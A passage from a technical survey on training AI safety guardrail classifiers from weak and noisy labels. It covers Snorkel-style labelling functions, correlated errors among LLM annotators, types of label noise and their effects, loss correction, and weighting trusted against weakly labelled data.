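In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to labels produced by code. A user writes *labelling functions*, small programs that take a record and either return a label or abstain. Each can be a keyword rule, a database lookup or another classifier. For a guardrail, one might return "harmful" if a prompt names a nerve agent and asks for quantities, and otherwise abstain.

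In the basic model, each function votes on a share β of records and is right in a share α of its votes. It therefore votes correctly with probability βα, votes incorrectly with probability β(1 − α), and abstains with probability 1 − β. The probability of abstaining is the same for harmful and safe records, so an abstention doesn't change the odds. If the second labeller in the example had abstained, the odds would be 9/2.33 ≈ 3.86 and the probability of harm would be 0.79.

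This treatment of abstentions doesn't suit one-sided rules, which are common in safety work. Suppose a rule only votes "harmful", and does so on 60% of harmful prompts and 1% of safe ones. An abstention should multiply the odds of harm by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4, but it has no effect in the basic model. Developers can fix this by treating "abstain" as a third vote, with its own rate for each class.

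Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method improves with more unlabelled data at the same rate as ordinary training with more labelled data. One condition is that the model correctly describes how the functions vote. Another is that the votes capture everything the text reveals about its class, which is unlikely for a handful of keyword rules.

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, turned data programming into a working system. Snorkel runs the labelling functions, estimates their accuracies from their agreements, and produces a probability for each record. A classifier then trains on those probabilities, much as it would on the split reviewer labels described earlier. The classifier can learn patterns that the functions miss. In a task on drug side effects, all 33 functions abstained on a sentence about magnesium and muscle weakness, but a neural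 network trained on Snorkel's labels classified it correctly. (Whether weak labels improve a classifier overall is a separate matter.)

The Snorkel paper also analyses when majority vote is good enough. If most records get only one vote, weighting the votes has few conflicts to resolve. If every record gets a great many votes from independent labellers who are better than chance on average, the majority is nearly always right without weighting. Weighting helps most in between. It raised label accuracy by 7.0 percentage points on a radiology task with 2.3 votes per record, and by 0.1 points on a chemistry task with 1.2 votes per record.

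Dependent functions are a bigger problem. In the earlier example with a duplicated labeller, the first labeller agrees with each copy 74% of the time, and the copies always agree with each other. The agreement formula therefore estimates an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 74% for the first labeller, but the true values are 80% and 90%. Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which five functions vote identically and are right half the time, and five independent functions are right 99% of the time. The model that assumes independence estimates an accuracy of 100% for the identical functions and 50% for the independent ones.

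Snorkel tries to prevent this by looking for pairs of functions that agree more often than their accuracies would explain and modelling them as correlated. The researchers tested it on 125 functions that participants in a user study had written for one task, many of them presumably redundant. With correlations included, the combined set reached an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's functions. On another task, adding too many correlations made the results worse.

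Simple methods have an advantage when nobody knows how the labellers depend on each other. Gao and Zhou (2013) note in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that majority vote is robust when the assumed model is wrong, whereas Dawid-Skene is sensitive to that error. A sensible precaution is to run both and have someone read a sample of the records where they differ.

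### Why several language models are not independent labellers

Models of one family often share training data, an architecture and a developer's idea of what counts as harmful. If one of them misreads a kind of slang, the others probably will too, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between independent labellers.

Models from different companies turn out to be only slightly better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

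*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

This number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many models a developer adds. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent labellers of the same accuracy. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, not much above the 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

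Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose, because a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most. But the pattern also held on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, where the nine judges were worth 2.7 votes, and on RewardBench, a test with a fixed answer key, where they were worth 2.0.

Another possible explanation is that some items are hard for everyone. GLAD, an extension of Dawid-Skene, allows for this by giving each record a difficulty as well as each labeller an ability. In Kohli's data, though, differences in difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy of 72.0% and the roughly 94% expected from independent voters with the same error rates. Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than majority vote on this data, at 70.7%, but slightly better on one of the other datasets, at 89.5% against 88.7%.

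In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied far more models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even after controlling for whether the same company made them, and this finding is more useful for labelling. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but there is no reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be more independent.

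Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. A developer who checks one labelling model against another can likewise mistake shared errors for correct labels and conclude that both models are accurate.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared flaws than they look, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw in their reasoning.

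Some evidence favours panels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that a majority vote of diverse models beat single models at labelling harmful election-related posts. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found that larger ensembles of models and prompts produced better labels on tests of factual consistency. These findings are compatible with Kohli's results, because a panel can beat its average member by cancelling out individual quirks and still fall short of its best member, as Kohli's did on three of four datasets. Developers usually don't know which member is best until they have some trusted labels.

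The practical risk with guardrail data is treating agreement among models as agreement among people. For example, Aegis 2.0's answer labels came from the majority vote of three language models. If those models' errors were as correlated as the ones Kohli measured, the three votes were equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for safety labels, so the figure is only a rough guide.

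### How accurate language models are as annotators

Accuracy varies so much between tasks that a general figure is of little use. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites Microsoft's results for automatic labelling, which range from 48% to 94%.

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to relabel a dataset of machine-written hate speech that people had already labelled. The model's label matched the human label on 86.4% of texts. Where they differed, the model more often called harmless texts hateful (748) than hateful texts harmless (270).

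The model caught 91.8% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 18% of harmless ones. Those rates may be tolerable in a dataset where nearly half the texts are hateful. If the rates stayed the same but only 5% of texts were hateful, about four in five of the "hateful" labels in the resulting training set would be wrong.

Accuracy also depended on which group the text was about. F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians, but about 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people. The data may explain some of this gap, because F1 tends to be higher where hateful texts are more common, and religious groups attracted the most hate. A single overall error rate would hide the gap, which matters to the people affected.

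Other studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 model outputs, including many in South Asian languages, and found a kappa of 0.64. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's harm ratings of counselling replies with two experts' verdicts. The model caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the replies the experts judged harmful, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The paper calls this alignment strong, which seems to overstate it. With agreement of 80% and a kappa of 0.35, chance agreement would be about 69%, so two labellers can match on most records mainly because both usually choose the more common label.

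Human labels are a fallible standard too. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuard's data that the researchers' own classifiers had scored between 0.35 and 0.65 for harm. Only 72% of the new labels matched the originals, with disagreements in both directions. Because these prompts were chosen for their difficulty, the mismatch rate for the whole dataset is probably much lower. The new annotators also had a kappa of only 0.55 with each other, so some of the mismatches must be their mistakes. Even so, a classifier's training labels are least dependable for the prompts that are hardest to classify.

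Nahum and colleagues found errors in 6% to 21% of the labels in four published datasets, none of them about safety. They had language models relabel the data and asked two experts to settle disagreements with the original labels. Crowd workers agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.07), while GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.71 across four different prompts. GPT-4's figure shows only that its labels were consistent, and they could be consistently wrong. The study also treated a label as correct whenever the models agreed with the original, so it missed any errors that the models and the original annotators shared. The comparison is therefore somewhat biased in the models' favor.

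These studies used models well behind the best ones available now, so current labellers may do better, but the kinds of mistakes they make may change more slowly. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' errors with the random errors researchers usually add to data for experiments. The models were much worse on some classes than others, and they confused classes related in meaning. Three different models made similar confusions.

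Errors like these harm a classifier more than random ones, because it can learn them as a rule. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that errors which depend on a record's content significantly weakened detectors of made-up answers, while random errors did not. Corrections can recover some of the loss. Ye and colleagues look up the labels of similar texts to find plausible alternatives to a suspect label, then train a second model to choose among them. This improved classifiers trained on language models' labels by about 7% on average. The method relies on similar texts having mostly correct labels, so it probably won't help much if a labeller mislabels a whole topic.

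### What a small trusted sample adds

A few hundred trusted records can settle questions that agreement between labellers leaves open, the most basic being how often each labeller is wrong on each class. For a guardrail, these error rates are the rates of missed harm and false alarms for every rule, model and annotator. If the sample is large enough, separate rates by language, topic and the groups a text mentions are also useful.

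Harmful records are rare, so a random sample often contains too few of them to estimate a labeller's miss rate precisely. A sample of 400 records with a 5% base rate contains about 20 harmful ones. If a labeller misses two of them, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. With 20 misses in 200 harmful records, the interval narrows to between 6% and 15%. The developer should therefore include extra records that are likely to be harmful, and correct for this when estimating the base rate. The sample must also include some records that every labeller called safe, or the developer can't detect harm that all the labellers miss.

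Trusted labels can also anchor the Dawid-Skene model. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a project with only two labellers, both language models, which is too few to determine their accuracies from the votes. The researchers used 400 human labels to set the starting confusion matrices, then ran the usual alternating steps on the rest of the data. With two labellers, many solutions fit equally well, so the result depends heavily on that starting point. It would be safer to keep the 400 human labels fixed throughout, so that the estimates can't drift away from them in later steps.

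With enough trusted records, a developer can avoid the independence assumption by estimating the probability of harm separately for each pattern of votes. Three labellers with two possible votes produce eight patterns. If reviewers checked 100 trusted records with the pattern "harmful, safe, safe" and found 65 of them harmful, the probability of harm for that pattern is about 0.65, even if the labellers tend to make the same mistakes. This works only if the sample has the same mix of harmful and safe records as the data, or the developer reweights it. Nine labellers produce 512 patterns, too many for most samples, but the developer can still count how often each pair is wrong about the same record and merge labellers that are nearly always wrong together.

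Finally, a developer can use trusted records to check whether a labeller's stated confidence matches its accuracy. To do this, the developer groups the records by confidence and compares the labeller's labels in each group with the trusted ones. About 90% of the labels a model gives with 90% confidence should be right. If only 70% are, the developer can replace the model's figure with 70%, and any rule that accepts labels above a confidence threshold should use the corrected value.

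Even a well-calibrated labeller deserves less confidence when another labeller disagrees. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, when the models were more than 95% confident that an existing label was wrong, experts agreed with the models over two-thirds of the time. That is well below 95%, but it doesn't prove the models were overconfident in general, because a human annotator had chosen the existing label in each case, which is some evidence that it was right.

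## How wrong labels change a safety classifier

The pattern of label errors usually affects a safety classifier more than the error rate does, particularly whether the errors fall at random, favour one class, or depend on what the text says. A classifier can learn well from data in which a fifth of the labels are wrong, but it can also miss one kind of attack entirely when fewer than 1% are wrong.

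### Random flips

In the simplest kind of label noise, every label has the same chance *r* of flipping, whatever the text and whatever its true class. Suppose a classifier is really wrong on a share *E* of records. It disagrees with a label either because the classifier is wrong and the label is right, with probability (1 − *r*)*E*, or because the classifier is right and the label is wrong, with probability *r*(1 − *E*). Adding the two gives its measured error:

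measured error = (1 − *r*)*E* + *r*(1 − *E*) = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*E*

With 20% of labels flipped at random, a classifier with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 23%, and one with a true error of 10% has a measured error of 26%. Both measured errors are far too high, but the better classifier still has the lower one. As long as the flip rate *r* is below one half, random flips never change the expected ranking of classifiers, so choosing the one that disagrees least with the labels is still the right strategy. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the theory, traces this result to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988.

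The price is that differences become harder to see. In the example, a true gap of 5 points shrank to 3, a factor of 1 − 2*r*. Chance variation in a measured rate falls only with the square root of the number of records, so detecting the smaller gap takes 1/(1 − 2*r*)² times as many. The same factor appears in Angluin and Laird's bound. To pick a classifier with true error below ε from *N* candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

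*m* ≥ 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2*r*)²)

labelled records. At 20% noise, (1 − 2*r*)² is 0.36, so 100,000 labels are worth about 36,000 clean ones. They are worth 64,000 at 10% noise, 16,000 at 30% and only 4,000 at 40%.

These figures are rough estimates of how many extra records make up for wrong labels. The bound assumes that one of the candidates is perfect, and the number of records it gives is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Diochnos notes that later work tightened it. For neural networks, which don't come from a finite list, a measure of the model's flexibility replaces ln *N*, but the noise factor stays the same.

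The formula also puts an upper limit on random flips. Measured error can't be lower than *r*, so if a classifier disagrees with 12% of the labels on records it hasn't trained on, at most about 12% of the labels on those records are random flips. This check can't detect consistent mistakes, because a classifier can learn to reproduce them.

### Errors that favour one class

Real labellers usually make more errors in one direction than the other. *Protect* (2025) describes guardrail classifiers for companies, trained on data that a stronger "teacher" model had relabelled. The teacher changed about 21% of the labels, mostly to clear items it judged to be wrongly marked as violations. Some of its changes may be wrong, but errors this lopsided don't fit the assumption that labels flip at random.

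Suppose a source labels 30% of harmful records safe and 2% of safe records harmful. Consider prompts worded so that a share *h* of them are truly harmful. The source will label this share of them harmful:

0.70*h* + 0.02(1 − *h*) = 0.02 + 0.68*h*

A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict 0.02 + 0.68*h* instead of *h*, the true probability of harm. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it flags a prompt only if *h* exceeds 0.48/0.68, or about 0.71, so prompts with *h* between 0.5 and 0.71 pass. More data with the same labeling errors won't help, since the classifier is predicting the labels correctly.

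*Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the general form of this linear relation. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) uses the term "corrupted Bayes classifier" for the rule that sets the threshold at a noisy probability of one half. Errors in the other direction make a classifier too strict. If a source labels 25% of safe records harmful and 2% of harmful ones safe, the classifier flags anything with a true probability of harm above about 0.34.

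A label source that errs far more often in one direction than the other can disable the classifier. If a keyword rule misses 60% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of safe ones, a classifier trained on its labels learns the probability 0.01 + 0.39*h*, where *h* is the true probability that a prompt is harmful. The learned probability never rises above 0.40, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing.

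This damage is easy to repair, because 0.01 + 0.39*h* still rises with *h*. More dangerous prompts still get higher scores, and moving the threshold to about 0.2 restores the intended behaviour. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a gamma-ray astronomy paper, likewise concludes that when errors depend only on the class, the only difficulty is finding the threshold. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) reports a related result for AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful record above a random safe one. The classifier with the best AUC on the corrupted labels also has the best AUC on clean ones. Both results require the two error rates to add up to less than 1, because the ranking reverses when the sum is above 1.

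However, the developer has to choose the new threshold using trusted records. Suppose 5% of prompts are harmful and the labels have the 30% and 2% error rates from the first example. About 1.6% of the records labelled safe are then harmful. A developer who tunes the classifier to flag at most 0.5% of the records labelled safe would have to let most of those harmful records through. Even a classifier that ranked every prompt perfectly would miss about two-thirds of all harmful prompts, but it would appear to meet its target when measured against the noisy labels.

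### Errors that follow the content

The third kind of noise depends on the text itself. For example, a labelling model may mislabel texts that use a new slang term for a drug, or label any request framed as fiction as safe. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) formalizes this problem by leaving the texts unchanged and letting the chance of a wrong label differ for each one.

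*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that wrong labels leave the best possible classifier unchanged if and only if the correct label remains the most likely one for every text. If a labeller gets a slang term wrong 40% of the time, a classifier trained on enough examples will still learn the right label, but at 60% it will learn the wrong one.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 training records, 1,000 use the slang in harmful requests. The labelling model marks 900 of these safe and makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 0.9%, and by the formula for random flips, the data would be equivalent to over 96,000 clean labels. But a classifier that learns these labels will give such requests about a 10% chance of being harmful and pass them. With a million records from the same source, 9,000 of these requests would be labelled wrongly and 1,000 correctly. The errors don't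 average out with more data because they all mark harmful requests as safe.

More data could make the classifier worse. If it is trained on only a few mislabelled slang requests, it might still judge such requests by their similarity to correctly labelled ones, because a pretrained model may already have learned what the slang means. Thousands of consistent "safe" labels would train that knowledge away. This is an inference from how such models learn.

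Some errors in guardrail data may be of this kind. *SafeLens* (2026), which describes a video guardrail, gives examples from the automatically labelled SafeWatch training set. One video that makes unverified medical claims is labelled "safe" when it should count as misinformation, and another is labelled "sexual content" although nothing in its images supports that. A few examples can't show whether the labeller misses medical misinformation in general, but if it does, a classifier trained on its labels probably will too.

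Terminology can confuse readers here. Diochnos classes content-dependent errors as noise "at random" and reserves "not at random" for errors an adversary chooses, whereas the older taxonomy he adapts also puts content-dependent errors under "not at random". (Chosen errors can do more damage at the same rate, and call for different defences.)

### Flipping labels in guardrail data

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), Na measured how random label flips affect a safety classifier. The classifier, LeanGuard, is a 395-million-parameter encoder, a model that reads the whole text and returns a label without writing anything. Na trained it on 127,465 conversations labeled for harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals, after flipping some of those labels at random. The comparison model was T5, an older model with 220 million parameters that writes its verdict as text. The scores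 are F1, averaged over the three tasks on public test sets.

| Labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard loses about 0.81 points for each 10% of labels flipped, and T5 loses about 1.55. With 10% of its labels flipped, LeanGuard still matches GuardReasoner-1B, a larger guardrail that writes out its reasoning first and scored 82.05 without added errors.

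The results closely fit the (1 − 2*r*)² rule, which predicts that flipping 25% of the labels is as bad as discarding three-quarters of the data. In a separate experiment, Na trained LeanGuard on a quarter of the data, and it scored 81.43. Interpolating between the scores at 20% and 30% noise gives about 81.05 for 25% noise. This agreement is only weak support for the rule, because LeanGuard's score changes little with the amount of data, so several other rules relating noise to data size would also fit.

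Each noisy score comes from one training run. Scores from repeated runs without added noise had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, so the overall decline is clear, but the size of each step is uncertain. "None" means no added errors; the original labels already contained some. The two models also differ in size, design and pretraining, any of which could explain why T5 declined faster. Na presents the results as evidence against the idea that heavier, reasoning guardrails are less affected by noise, but didn't train a reasoning guardrail on flipped labels.

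Average F1 may also miss the damage that matters most in deployment, because a classifier could keep most of its F1 while getting worse at separating the most dangerous texts from the rest. LeanGuard, when trained without added noise, caught 44.8% of harmful content at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content. Na doesn't report this figure for the noisy runs.

### Why random flips are the easy case

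A classifier can learn the pattern in systematic label errors, but random errors have no pattern to learn. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of error using BERT, a 2018 Google encoder and a forerunner of the model behind LeanGuard. On news articles in four categories, replacing 70% of the labels with random wrong ones reduced accuracy by only about 10%. Accuracy held up because the wrong labels were spread evenly over three categories, about 23% each, so the correct label, at 30%, was still the most common.

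They then trained on news in Hausa and Yorùbá, with labels assigned by rules. One rule, for example, labeled an article "Africa" if it mentioned an African country or capital. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with human labels. The Hausa labels had a lower error rate than the English ones, but accuracy fell far more. The comparison isn't clean, because the Hausa dataset had only 2,045 training articles and the English one had 108,000. A follow-up, *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023), left out random flips because BERT handles them well.

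Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled test on TRIVIA+, their dataset for detecting hallucinations (answers that a source document doesn't support). They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on several versions of the labels and tested each resulting model on human-verified labels. In two versions, they put the errors where annotators had really disagreed. For the "careless annotator" version, they adopted all of one randomly chosen annotator's labels that differed from the final ones, adding more annotators if needed to reach 15% noise. For "dissenting labels", they replaced final labels with ones that some annotator had given and the others had outvoted.

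| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-verified | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| 15% random flips | 63.1% | 73.2% |
| 15% dissenting labels | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| 15% from careless annotators | 63.8% | 69.8% |
| Labels from a language model | 64.3% | 70.1% |

All the noisy labels lowered F1 by about the same amount, with random flips marginally the worst. The more realistic errors lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, while random flips raised it by half a point. Random flips can hardly have improved the detector, so that gain gives some idea of how much these numbers vary by chance. The dataset has only 3,224 answers, and the test set is a fraction of that. Chen and colleagues also set the detector's threshold to maximise F1, which could hide the kind of threshold shift described above.

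The previous section repeated a claim from the introduction to their paper that only content-dependent errors hurt detectors significantly. The paper's results don't support that claim, and its discussion of them reports no significant difference between random and content-dependent errors.

This is weaker evidence about guardrails than it may seem. Checking an answer against a document is a different task from judging harm, and it may produce different mistakes. The realistic errors in TRIVIA+ were also scattered across hard records. None of these experiments mislabelled an entire slang or attack style in guardrail data, which is the case the theory gives most reason to worry about. A developer could test this with little effort by labelling every example of one attack style in a trusted dataset as safe, retraining, and measuring how many attacks of that style get through.

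### Memorising wrong labels

The theory above assumes that a classifier learns general patterns. Large neural networks can also memorise individual records, including any wrong labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which networks first learn simple patterns that most records share and later fit the labels that contradict those patterns.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) explains why. With the standard loss, a record labelled harmful pushes the predicted probability of harm, *p*, up with strength 1 − *p*, and a record labelled safe pushes it down with strength *p*. In a group of similar harmful prompts with 20% wrongly labelled safe, *p* starts at about 0.5, so the correct records push with a combined strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the wrong ones with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. As *p* rises, the difference shrinks, and the two sides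 balance at *p* = 0.8. Above that the wrong records push harder. At *p* = 0.95, their combined strength is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, against 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the correct ones. Once *p* reaches the balance point, the network can reduce its loss only by telling the records apart, perhaps by an unusual name or a typing error, and it starts to memorise.

Zhu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on correctly labelled test data peaked and then fell sharply as it fitted the wrong labels. The simplest defence is early stopping, which ends training when the score on held-out data peaks. This works even if some held-out labels are randomly flipped, because random flips don't change which version of the classifier scores best. But if the held-out labels share a systematic error with the training labels, early stopping will favour the version that has learned that error best.

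LeanGuard went through its training data only once, which Na gives as a reason for its robustness. With no added label noise, a longer schedule raised its score to 83.37. Na doesn't report results for the longer schedule with flipped labels, where memorisation would be a bigger risk.

The same pattern may appear outside classification. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. Early on, the model's most frequent answer became more accurate at a similar rate on problems with right and wrong references. Later, the problems with wrong references fell behind. The researchers used this early improvement to replace suspect references with answers the model gave consistently and increasingly often.

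However, networks don't always learn correct labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks fitted wrong labels faster than right ones on arithmetic tasks and handwritten digits. That result may not apply to guardrails, because the networks trained on the whole dataset at every step, while guardrails train on small batches (16 records at a time for LeanGuard). *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) is more relevant. It compared human mistakes in labelling images with artificial ones at the same rate, and found that networks memorised the human mistakes more easily. This is probably because people tend to mislabel misleading images, where the wrong label has some visible support.

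Some methods treat records with a high loss partway through training as probably mislabelled, on the assumption that a network fits correct labels first. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with randomly flipped labels, the loss separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC above 90%. The separation was much worse with labels made by rules, because BERT learned the right and wrong labels at similar speeds.

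A filter that removes high-loss records could harm a guardrail. Consistently mislabelled slang is easy to learn and gets a low loss, so the filter keeps it. A rare new attack with a correct "harmful" label gets a high loss because nothing else in the data resembles it, so the filter may remove it. *SafeLens* instead filters records by their influence on the trained model, and acknowledges that this filter may also discard correctly labelled records. Having someone review the records a filter selects is safer than deleting them automatically.

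### Correcting the loss with estimated error rates

If a developer knows how often a source mislabels each class, they can build those rates into training. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) calls one version of this *forward correction*. The classifier predicts *p*, the probability that a record is truly harmful. The training code converts *p* into the probability that the source would label the record harmful, which is 0.02 + 0.68*p* with the error rates used earlier. The loss then compares this converted probability with the source's label. In use, the classifier returns *p* without the conversion.

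If the classifier gives a prompt a 99% chance of being harmful but the label is "safe", the ordinary loss is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, which pushes the classifier hard towards the label. The corrected loss is −ln(0.98 − 0.68 × 0.99), or about 1.2, because this source often labels harmful prompts "safe". If the classifier gives a prompt a 1% chance of being harmful but the label is "harmful", the correction lowers the loss only from 4.6 to 3.6, because "harmful" labels from this source are more reliable.

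Patrini and colleagues proved that forward correction leads to the same classifier as training on clean labels, given the true error rates, unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. They also proposed a way to estimate the error rates without trusted records. A classifier trained on the noisy labels should give an unmistakably harmful prompt a score of 0.70, because the source labels 70% of such prompts as harmful, so the highest scores can be used to estimate the error rate. This works only if the data contains some unmistakable examples and the classifier has learned the label probabilities accurately.

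They tested the method by adding label errors to film reviews and to CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. The table gives accuracy at the highest error rates in each test, which were 40% in one direction and 5% in the other for the reviews, and 60% for the images.

| Test | No added noise | Noisy, uncorrected | Corrected with true rates | Corrected with estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
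| Film reviews, simple network | 86.7% | 58.1% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 87.8% | 71.4% | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 68.5% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

Correction using the true rates recovers most or all of the lost accuracy. When the rates are estimated, the results range from nearly that good to slightly worse than no correction. The estimates were poorest on CIFAR-100, possibly because it has few images per category.

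The earlier example shows how much a bad estimate matters. The source labels 30% of harmful records safe. If the developer believes the rate is 10%, the corrected classifier flags prompts only when their true probability of harm is above about 0.65, which is little better than the uncorrected 0.71. If the developer believes the rate is 50%, the threshold drops to about 0.35 and the classifier flags too many prompts. A trusted sample with 20 harmful records is too small to estimate the rate accurately enough. A sample of that size in the previous section only narrowed a miss rate to between 1% and 32%.

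Zhu and colleagues gained much less from correction than Patrini and colleagues did. They gave BERT the true error rates and tried three other ways of handling noise. The best method beat plain training with early stopping by less than 4 points with artificial errors and less than 1.5 with labels made by rules. The type of error helps explain the difference between the two studies. Zhu and colleagues' artificial errors left the correct label the most common one in each class, so there was little for a correction to fix. In Patrini and colleagues' film reviews, the lopsided errors moved the effective threshold from 0.5 to about 0.82. For a two-class guardrail with errors like that, choosing a new threshold on trusted records might recover much of the same accuracy with less work.

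Neither remedy helps much when errors depend on content, because a single pair of error rates averages over all the text. In the slang example, the source labels 90% of one group of harmful prompts safe and makes no mistakes on the rest. If the dataset has 10,000 harmful prompts in all, the average rate is 9%, and correcting for 9% barely changes what the classifier learns about the slang. A developer could estimate a separate rate for each topic, language or attack style, but each estimate needs its own trusted sample, and someone first has to suspect that the labeller is unreliable there.

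## When adding weak data helps and when it harms

A classifier trained on a few hundred trusted records makes some mistakes only because of which records happened to be in the set. Adding thousands of weakly labelled records reduces this random error, but it also teaches the classifier the weak source's consistent mistakes, which don't shrink as the data grows. Weak data therefore helps while random error is the bigger problem, and it can do harm once the developer has enough trusted records.

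### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to estimate what share of a pool of prompts is harmful, and the true share is about half. Counting each label as 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe" gives a variance of 0.25 per label. The developer has 1,000 trusted labels and 100,000 weak ones, and the weak source is off by 5 percentage points, a bias of 0.05. The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus its squared bias:

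- Trusted labels alone: 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025
- Weak labels alone: 0.25/100,000 + 0.05² ≈ 0.0025
- Both pooled by count: 0.25/101,000 + (0.99 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.00245

Pooling makes the error about ten times as large as it is with the trusted labels alone, because the weak labels get 99% of the weight and nearly all of their bias remains.

The developer could instead give the weak estimate a weight *w* and the trusted estimate 1 − *w*. The error is then (1 − *w*)² × 0.00025 + *w*² × 0.0025, which is smallest when *w* is about 9%. This cuts the error by about 9% compared with using the trusted labels alone, so the 100,000 weak labels help about as much as 100 extra trusted ones. Adding a million more weak labels would make little difference, because no number of them can help more than 0.25/0.05² = 100 extra trusted labels would.

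The same weak labels help far more when a developer has few trusted labels. The errors below are relative to using the trusted labels alone.

| Trusted labels | Error after pooling by count | Best weight on the weak estimate | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 83% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 9% | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 1% | 0.99 |

These weights assume that the developer knows the size of the bias but not its direction. A developer who knew both could subtract the bias and use every weak label. The example illustrates the trade-off but does not model a neural classifier, which has to learn a decision for every kind of text rather than estimate a single number.

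### The weighted objective

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out a version of this trade-off for classifiers. They assumed a small set of *target* data, like the data the classifier will meet in use, and a larger set of *source* data that differs from it in some way. An earlier paper, *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, calls the source "large but inaccurate" and the target "small but accurate", which also describes the weakly labelled and trusted tiers fairly well. Training minimises

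α × (average loss on trusted records) + (1 − α) × (average loss on weak records)

With α = 1, the classifier trains only on the trusted tier. Setting α to the trusted tier's share of all records gives ordinary pooling, and α = 0.5 gives the two tiers equal total weight. With 1,000 trusted and 100,000 weak records, each trusted record then counts 100 times as much as a weak one.

Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier trained this way. Leaving out constants and small terms, its error exceeds that of the best available classifier by at most about

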